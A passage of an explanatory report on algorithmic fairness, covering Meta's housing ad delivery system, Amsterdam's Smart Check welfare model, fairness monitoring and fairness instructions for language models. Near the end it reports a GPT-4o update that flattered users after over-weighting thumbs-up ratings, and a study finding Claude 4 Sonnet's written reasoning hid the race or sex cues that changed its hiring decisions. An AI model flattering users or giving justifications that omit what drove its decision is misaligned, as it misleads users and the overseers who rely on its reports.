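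Six tests of one hair-product advert show that the system can level down, but not how often it did so with real housing adverts. The two copies of each advert also had different audiences, to stop them bidding against each other, so some of the differences may come from competition from other advertisers. For the result on variance, the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of adverts with the system on, which makes those adverts look close to the target almost by construction. A separate check, based on the number of accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists, supports the estimate. It implied that 43% of the audience was Black, compared with 42% by the first method.

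Meta later voluntarily extended the system to American employment and credit adverts, as Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, but the settlement's targets applied only to housing. The hair-product advert's audience was 60–65% Black with the system off, 55–60% when the researchers declared the advert as employment or credit, and 43–44% when they declared it as housing. One advert is weak evidence, but it suggests that Meta's system did much less where no court could enforce a target, so even a flawed target may have achieved more than a voluntary promise.

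### After June 2026

The Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The settlement bound Meta only during its four-year term, so unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to run the system, meet the targets or pay a reviewer.

It is unclear whether Meta still does any of this. Neither the company nor the department appears to have announced an extension, a replacement or a shutdown. In December 2023 Austin promised that Meta would post further reviewer reports on the same page, but as of July 2026 the page had not been updated since. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists reports only up to December 2024. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated in May 2026, still barred housing advertisers from choosing users by gender or postcode, but it covers whom advertisers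 may target and does not mention the Variance Reduction System.

Meta may have reason to keep the system, because the department's promise not to sue over the same allegations was due to end with the settlement. But without a reviewer, outsiders would have to run paired adverts again to find out whether delivery had changed.

### Levelling down and hidden subgroups

Levelling down is a risk wherever a system has to close a gap, because making predictions worse is always possible, while making them better may not be. Suppose hospital software finds 90% of the ill patients in one group and 80% in another. It can equalise the rates immediately by missing more ill patients in the first group, whereas finding more in the second may require better records or more tests.

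Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods close gaps in this way, and that researchers rarely report or justify the losses. Parfit's objection to levelling down applies to these methods. The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed, because a place one person loses goes to someone else.

Equal averages can also hide unequal treatment within groups. Suppose an advert's eligible audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, all equally active on Facebook, but the advert goes only to Black men and white women. If men receive half of the impressions, so do Black users, and the variance is zero for both sex and race even though no Black woman sees the advert.

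Michael Kearns and colleagues named this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. Nothing suggests that Meta's system did it, but a measure that treats sex and race separately could not have detected it. Ebadolahi's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) criticises the system for ignoring combinations of traits and for leaving out disability and national origin, both of which the Fair Housing Act covers.

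Checking every combination of traits soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, many with too few people to measure. Kearns and colleagues proposed checking a large set of subgroups defined by simple rules, and giving larger subgroups more weight. One algorithm trains the model while another searches for the subgroup the model treats worst, and the first then has to correct the problem. They proved that this search is extremely hard in the worst case, but approximations worked on real data. Someone still has to decide which traits the search may use.

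### Equal precision by rejecting the best applicants

Some fairness measures can make it optimal to choose the wrong people within a group. Suppose a bank earns €100 on each loan a customer repays and loses €100 on each default. Precision here is the share of borrowers who repay.

| | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Expected profit if the bank lends to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 70% | €12,000 |
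| Group B, weaker applicants | 100 | 70% | €4,000 |
| Group B, stronger applicants | 100 | 90% | €8,000 |

If the bank lends to everyone, it expects to make €24,000, but precision is 70% in group A and 80% in group B. Suppose a regulator then requires equal precision. Any loans to group A will have a precision of 70%, and even one loan to a stronger applicant in group B would raise that group's precision above 70%. The bank could comply by lending only to group B, for an expected profit of €12,000. It would make more, €16,000, by lending to group A and the weaker half of group B, which means turning away the 100 people most likely to repay.

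Baumann, Anikó Hannák and Christoph Heitz showed that this can happen in general. Under equal precision, the best rule for one group is sometimes to accept people below a certain score instead of above it. An auditor who saw only the bank's two precision figures would find them equal. Statistical parity and equal miss rates do not have this effect, because the best rule under either still picks the most promising members of each group.

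### Repairing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding constant the features that the objective omits. If a system cannot reduce anything people value outside its objective, any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. They admit this is hard when nobody has a full list of what people value. In the Meta case, at least part of the list is known. Imana and colleagues recommend that an advert get at least as many impressions as it would have had without the system. They also suggest changing how the auction sets prices, so that Meta bears part of the cost.

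Other changes could address the gaps in the terms. Meta could measure variance by the number of people reached, and meet its targets separately for small and large adverts. The reviewer could check whether most of the adverts that missed the limit were large. Ebadolahi adds that the goal should not depend on how Meta delivered adverts in the past, which would rule out the current eligible ratio.

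Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler system. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the great majority of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group, and so cost less per person. Equality therefore did not require the higher costs, which came from Meta's design.

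Splitting the budget is not yet a replacement, because equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions and the number of campaigns grows quickly as more traits are added. Housing advertisers could not split it themselves, because Meta forbids them to target by gender and they often don't know who is in their audience. Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes, but its software would then openly treat people differently by race and sex, which carries the same legal risk as separate thresholds for each group.

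Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum standards to prevent levelling down. A hospital might have to find at least 85% of ill patients in every group. Ignoring patients in the better-served group would then not help it comply, although a gap between groups could remain above the minimum. The bank needs a different rule, under which it must never reject an applicant while accepting a less promising one from the same group. It then cannot equalise precision while lending to both groups. The regulator would have to choose another measure, which is better than having the bank satisfy this one by turning away its best applicants.

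None of these repairs covers every omission, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also recommend revising the objective as its effects become clear. They prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the system does not waste resources, people include the features that matter most at each revision, and the system changes the world slowly enough for them to react. The settlement with Meta provided for reports every four months, but its modification clause allowed changes only when both sides agreed. After Imana and colleagues published their findings in 2025, the Justice Department would have needed Meta's consent under that clause to start counting people instead of impressions.

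## Checking whether fairness in testing survives in use

Meta's system kept meeting its targets in use, and the argument was over whether they were the right targets. A system can also pass its fairness test and then fail the same test on real people. This happened with Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam's welfare department built and let journalists examine.

### What Amsterdam built

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen every application for welfare and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the screening, aiming to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations.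 Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that analysed the model, says the predicted label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation, as the city admitted.

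The city chose the false positive share as its fairness measure. Officials reasoned that the harm comes from needless investigations, so every group should face the same number of them per person.

### The Participation Council's objection

The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after a presentation in late 2021 and two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council also objected to using year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic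 control.

The 3% figure partly supports the council. If the city investigates 7% of applicants, roughly the share caseworkers used to flag, most of them will have committed no fraud, even if the model catches every case. But the model was also meant to detect honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, and those are more common than fraud.

The developers removed age and some other variables and continued. This addressed the complaint about age, but the council's main objection was to scoring applicants at all, which no choice of variables could have resolved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. The elected city council had even less influence. Its members heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed"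 and not asked to vote.

The city abolished the Participation Council soon afterwards. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) repealed the council's founding ordinance, following a proposal of 12 December 2023. There is no sign that Smart Check was the reason. A successor has at most twelve seats and reserves at least six for benefit recipients or their organisations, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025).

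### Which group looked wronged

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
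| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, and to Dutch people by the last. The city rejected the last measure as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the predictions.

Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group who needed no investigation, about 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applicants. The base rates in these data were therefore about 60% and 47%, a gap large enough that the measures were bound to conflict. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

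The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### The correction and the pilot

Officials then reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had needed investigation, and more weight to those in which Western applicants had. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

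The correction shifted some of the problem to other measures and groups. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially when measured by the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, did worse after the change. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal treatment by migration background could still leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off.

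In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June–August and openresearch.amsterdam to April–August. The official entry, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, gives April–July in its text, but its start-date field is empty. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each one, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening and that the city could therefore no longer compare the two.

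The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. Almost every bias found in the first test had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. The city concluded that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports had counts of right and wrong flags for each group, so its account is more detailed. But city staff ran the calculations for it, because privacy law prevented them from sharing individual records. When they re-ran parts of the analysis, they could not fully reproduce their earlier results.

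In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's end to autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the screening, though the city had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision".

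### Why the bias may have reversed

Part of the failure came from a difference in base rates. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, because caseworkers had already picked out the suspicious ones. In ordinary use, caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. Suppose the true base rates were 50% in training and 7% in use, and the two groups differed in no other way. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Adjusting for the lower base rate in use multiplies those odds by 7/93, so an applicant just above the threshold would have had about a 9% chance of needing investigation, not 56%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

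That explains the excess flags, which Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed, but it doesn't explain the reversal, even though false positive shares rise when base rates fall. If the correction had equalised the shares at 14%, with base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, the false positive rates would have been about 35% and 26%. If those rates had stayed the same while both base rates fell to 10%, the shares would have risen to 31% and 24%. Non-Dutch applicants would have done worse than Dutch ones, the opposite of what happened.

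Something else probably changed too. The model had been trained on people whom caseworkers found suspicious, but in the pilot it scored everyone. Applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those in 2021, and weights tuned to one population may have overcorrected in another. The pilot's errors were in the same direction as the caseworkers', so the human judgements behind the labels may have contributed. None of these explanations accounts very well for the difference by sex, because the city had not corrected for sex. Or nothing may have changed, and the pilot may have been too small to measure the gap.

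### How many people a check needs

Suppose the true false positive share is 10% for men and 12.2% for women, a relative difference of 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no gap, a city needs in each group

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5%, 0.84 from the 80%, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. This gives 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.107) / 0.000484, or about 3,200 people per group.

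Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 people. If half were women, it had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting such a gap, and luck alone would produce one at least as large about one time in six. These odds depend heavily on the assumed 10% rate. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, which is also a 22% difference, 1,400 people per group would be enough to detect the gap, and luck would produce one at least as large in the pilot only about one time in 30. The women's figure is therefore a reason for concern but not proof that the model was biased. Lighthouse Reports also compared eight overlapping groupings, and with that many comparisons, one may well show a gap by chance.

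De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's rate, reaching 6,400 applicants would have taken about a year if the pilot lasted three months, and about 20 months if it lasted five, so the disputed dates affect whether 12 months would have been enough. Detecting the same gap takes much longer for a small group. If the group of concern is a tenth of all applicants, it requires about 1,900 of the group's members and 19,000 applicants altogether, twelve times as many as in the pilot.

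The city's standard for continuing was also impossible to meet. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain that it was not discriminating, and no sample can provide that certainty. A more practical rule would have set a margin. If the false positive share is around 10%, about 1,700 people in each group are enough to estimate the gap between groups to within two percentage points either way.

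### Drift

Even a large pilot describes only the period in which it ran. *Applied and Filtered*, the audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that the gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted for a job narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An auditor who had looked at only one of those years would have misjudged the other. Nobody can say why the gap narrowed, because the agency's analysts, who search a commercial platform for candidates, kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for choosing people, and the platform did not record whom its filters left out.

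The gap between groups can also change when the model stays the same. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) followed credit models over several years of partly simulated data. The gap in approval rates between racial groups varied from about one to three percentage points overall, and from about one to eight among people who would have repaid. The gaps changed most in a simulated recession, when employment began to affect the predictions more.

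Software for catching this is still immature. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* notes that the toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn evaluate a model at a single point in time, and that a well-known checklist for machine learning systems includes seven monitoring tests, none of them for fairness. Amazon sells a tool that recalculates bias measures for each period and sends an alert when one falls outside a set range.

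Judging each period separately has two weaknesses. A city that tests for a gap every month at the 5% level has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, and it can miss a small gap that never goes away. The paper proposes a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses. After each month's gap *x*, the running total becomes

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *k*)

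where *k* is the gap that officials will tolerate. If *k* is one point and the monthly gaps are 2, 3, 1, 3, 2 and 3 points, the total goes 1, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8. With an alarm set at anything above 6, officials hear about it in the sixth month. A rule that waited for a single month with a five-point gap would have stayed silent.

Someone has to choose the alarm level. Setting it too low causes frequent false alarms, and setting it too high delays real ones. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies the method to gaps between groups of patients, therefore reports both the average time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. It describes its results as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

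All of these methods depend on knowing which flags were wrong, and that information arrives late or never. Ferrara points out that impossibility theorems limit how well fairness can be estimated without known outcomes. A city can count flags per group on the day it makes them, but it must wait until the investigations end to count the wrongful ones.

### Decisions that change later scores

Drift can also come from the system's own decisions. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that a lending rule can satisfy a fairness measure today and leave the group it was meant to help with lower credit scores tomorrow. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. For someone who repays with probability *ρ*, the expected change is

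Δ = *c*₊ × *ρ* + *c*₋ × (1 − *ρ*)

with *c*₊ the gain from repaying and *c*₋, a negative number, the loss from defaulting.

In an invented example, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the probability of repayment, *ρ*, is above two-thirds. The bank earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €400 on a default, so it expects a profit only if *ρ* is above 80%. A disadvantaged group has 1,000 members, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 600 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

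| Share of the group who get loans | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | −6 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. The group benefits if the bank lends somewhat more than it would like, but is harmed if the bank lends much more. Suppose 70% of a larger, advantaged group have a 90% chance of repaying, and a regulator requires equal lending rates. The bank earns an average of €50 on each extra loan to the advantaged group and loses an average of €200 on each loan to someone with a 40% chance of repaying. If the advantaged group is more than four times as large, the bank makes the most money by lending to 70% of each group. The approval rates are then equal, but the disadvantaged group's average score falls by six points.

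Equalising approval among people who would repay can avoid this harm, because it often requires fewer loans. But Liu and colleagues found cases where it did worse than equal lending rates, and cases where it gave the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a profit-maximising bank would. They also found that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score if its lending standards are stricter than the borrowers' own interests require, as this bank's are.

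The result depends heavily on the records being right. If the bank has underestimated the group, and the 600 people it rates at 40% actually have a 70% chance of repaying, lending to 70% of the group raises the average score by about 14 points, which is much better for the group than the bank's own choice. Anyone who wants to use this research against equal lending rates first has to show that the bank's scores are accurate for the group.

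Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the group's improvement directly, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% and give up €10,000 in profit. This approach requires forecasting how a loan will affect people. Their model also predicts only one step ahead and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged.

Some recent work that looks further ahead is more encouraging. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) argues that the trade-off between fairness and a lender's returns comes largely from looking at only one period, because lending that improves people's scores creates better customers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, work out when a fairer policy ends up better for both sides. Before launch, officials typically choose among models where more fairness always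 costs the bank money. If fairness is measured by the position of the worst-off group, the models that put the least weight on it turn out worse for everyone whenever a disadvantaged borrower at the bank's break-even point would cost the bank less as a customer after getting a loan than after being refused one. In the example above, someone with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average from a loan, so this condition would probably hold.

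When the measure is the gap between groups, the bank may also refuse more people in the advantaged group, and its gains have to outweigh that loss. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that if a bank aims only to predict correctly, its accuracy can improve because its customers' finances got worse. People who will almost certainly default are easy to classify.

These models assume rules for how scores change, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Researchers still have trouble accounting for people who change their behaviour in response to a policy, and *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) says standard methods fail here. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with another difficulty, that a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

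Welfare checks could have similar effects. Smart Check used applicants' assets and earlier benefits as features. If a needless investigation delays a payment and someone runs down their savings, their next score will reflect the lower savings. The investigation's findings would also have become training data for the next model. The pilot was too short to reveal either effect.

### A monitoring plan

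Officials should design the monitoring before launch, because most of the data it needs cannot be reconstructed later. For every application, the city should log the date, the model version, the threshold, the score, the decision, what the investigator found and how long payment took. It should store data on age, sex and nationality in a separate place, where analysts can use them for statistics but caseworkers cannot see them. To measure delayed effects, the city also needs to find out whether people applied again, fell into debt or gave up.

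Experts also need to examine a random sample of unflagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, as Amsterdam's experts did with flagged ones before the pilot. And caseworkers need to keep screening a random share of applications without seeing the model's score, so that the city can always compare the model with their decisions.

The log is useful only if particular results lead to particular actions.

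| What happens | How soon it can show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags far more people than forecast | Weeks | The manager of the screening team pauses it |
| The running total of the gap passes its limit | Months | Analysts outside the project report to the alderman, who must decide by a fixed date |
| Someone changes the model, the threshold or the benefit rules | At once | The city repeats its tests before further use |
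| The evidence is still too thin on an agreed date | Known at launch | The system stops unless the city council votes to continue |

The first of these would probably have caught Smart Check's simplest fault without waiting for any investigation to finish. If a model should flag 7% of applicants, 400 applications should produce about 28 flags, and 45 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

Someone who did not build the system should have the power to stop it. Groot Wassink had that power and used it, although members of the project team wanted to continue. The advisory council of benefit recipients should be able to demand a review, since its members may hear about needless home visits before these appear in any statistics.

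All this costs money, and some cities will never have enough applicants to check the smaller groups. Hilde Weerts, the computer scientist who co-wrote the earlier paper on Goodhart's law, reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that such systems could work in some cases, but keeping one running properly is so expensive that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud in the first place. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk profiling now and legislators to ban it (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). A city that cannot afford the samples would never find out whether its system was fair, so it has good reason to stop using risk profiling, whatever it thinks of a general ban.

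Public records also have to be kept up to date. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still contains the claim that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

If a system is stopped, its replacement should go through the same checks. Amsterdam could switch Smart Check off because it still had caseworkers who knew how to screen applications, but the city has several times postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

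## Telling a language model to be fair

Lighthouse Reports could trace part of Smart Check's failure to one number, its threshold of 0.56. A city that gave the same job to a language model might have no such number to examine, only a written instruction and a model that a company had already trained to respond to words like "equally" in a particular way.

### From a principle to a score

At first a language model only learns to continue text, and it learns from prejudiced writing as well as fair-minded writing. To change its behaviour, the developer writes down principles and rewards answers that fit them. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score *r*, so that

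P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score well.

The written principles influence training through the people or models that compare responses. OpenAI's first Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included the default "Encourage fairness and kindness". OpenAI planned to use the document as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work with human ratings, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec*. Models can also do the rating. Anthropic uses its equivalent document, a "constitution" for its Claude models, to rank responses, as Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Claude also uses it to write synthetic training data, according to Anthropic.

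A model told to be fair is optimised for a score that approximates what raters would think of an answer with that instruction in mind, rather than for the instruction itself. Discrimination is easy to miss because a rater usually judges answers to one request at a time. A polite, well-argued rejection of a job applicant looks fine by itself, even if the model would have offered the same person an interview under another name.

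Goodhart's law applies to these scores too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to users' immediate ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and that the model had become insincerely supportive. OpenAI already had a written principle against flattery, but the ratings encouraged it. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine.

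*SpecEval* (2025) measured how closely models keep to such documents. It tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 written statements of behaviour, used other models to judge the answers, and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. That figure is approximate because the judging models may have made mistakes.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains why the company generally prefers to train a model's judgement rather than give it strict rules. Rules make violations easier to identify and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, but they can go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. Judgement can adapt, "but at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

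The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 includes equal treatment among its ethical standards, alongside privacy and the rule of law, as a University of Oxford commentary notes. Claude is meant to weigh these values against each other without a formula. On politics, it should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also avoid false balance where the facts favour one side.

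OpenAI relies more on ranking its instructions. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec had a rule headed "Uphold fairness", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists ahead of user-level rules such as taking an objective point of view. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness is not among them. Objectivity remains a strong default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess that they want one.

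Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes an example in which someone who once told ChatGPT "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of government agencies. The good answer gives the arguments of supporters and critics, while the bad one complains about the court's conservative majority. The same section also covers a kind of equality between users. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* quotes OpenAI as writing that nobody should have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

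Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. That seems right for equality. Suppose an official asks which nationality cheats most on benefits, and the records show a difference only because investigators checked one group more often. Giving both parties' views would not help much, because the model would have to detect the measurement problem in the records.

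Both companies accept that their documents will not settle every case. Anthropic expects its constitution to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases", and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement where instructions don't address a situation. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Both documents serve the companies as well as the public. One stated aim of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, writing for Oxford, points out that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he still credits the constitution with contributing meaningfully to transparency and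 accountability.

To check whether a model follows such principles, a developer again needs numbers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a months-long effort to "translate principles into a measurable signal". Someone has to decide what counts as bias, just as Amsterdam's officials had to choose the false positive share.

### Diversity in the wrong place

In February 2024, Google's Gemini model produced pictures that showed Nazi soldiers in 1943 as racially diverse. Google suspended the model's generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Showing a range makes sense for a request such as "a doctor", because a model that copies its training pictures may show mostly white men.

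*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this was a symptom of a wider problem, which is that developers and testers too often treat any distinction between groups as unfair. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In half the questions, the right answer depends on the group. For example, an American shop that bans headwear can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but may have to accommodate a hijab. In the other half, the groups should get the same answer. The researchers then calculate two scores:

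difference awareness = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*)

Among questions where a difference between groups matters, *A* is the number the model answers correctly, *B* the number where it picks the wrong group and *C* the number where it treats the groups alike. Among questions where it should treat the groups alike, *D* and *E* are the numbers of times it picks one group or the other. Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions where a difference matters, and picks a group in 200 questions where it should treat them alike. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Guessing would give one third on both.

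GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on these. Across the ten models, more capable ones were better at contextual awareness but no better at difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to "neither" when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

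The factual half of the test is stronger evidence than the rest. Four of the eight sets depend on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark some of the "correct" answers wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise people to choose the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging across them. The tests also date from late 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. But better models won't remove the ambiguity in the prompts, because "be unbiased" can mean ignoring group membership or taking it into account. American courts have been divided over the same choice for decades.

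### Changing the name on a CV

In hiring, most people want a model to ignore race and sex. Researchers often test this by giving a model the same CV twice with different names. This test is narrower than counterfactual fairness because only the name changes.

Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate worked well. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still worked when the task looked more like real recruitment. They varied the names on 111 real CVs from information technology, and told each model to act as a screening agent and answer yes or no on whether to interview each candidate. They averaged the results over four warnings against bias.

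The researchers tested four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. With little context, these models showed racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. An employer that interviewed 50% of one group and 39% of another, an 11-point gap, would fail the four-fifths rule.

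The bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men in every model and setting where it appeared. An auditor who looked only for discrimination against Black candidates or women would have missed it. Removing the diversity language that came from Meta's careers page made little difference to the bias.

Small changes to the task also had unpredictable effects. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. A city or employer could therefore test an instruction and find no bias, then get a different result after adding a sentence about its budget.

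The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases. A rejected candidate would have received a plausible reason that omitted a factor that changed the decision. This is a serious problem for accountability, because a forum that asks for a justification could get one that is well written but false.

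Removing names does not solve the problem either. When the researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymised CVs, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. College prestige could explain part of this, but a correction aimed only at race greatly reduced the gap.

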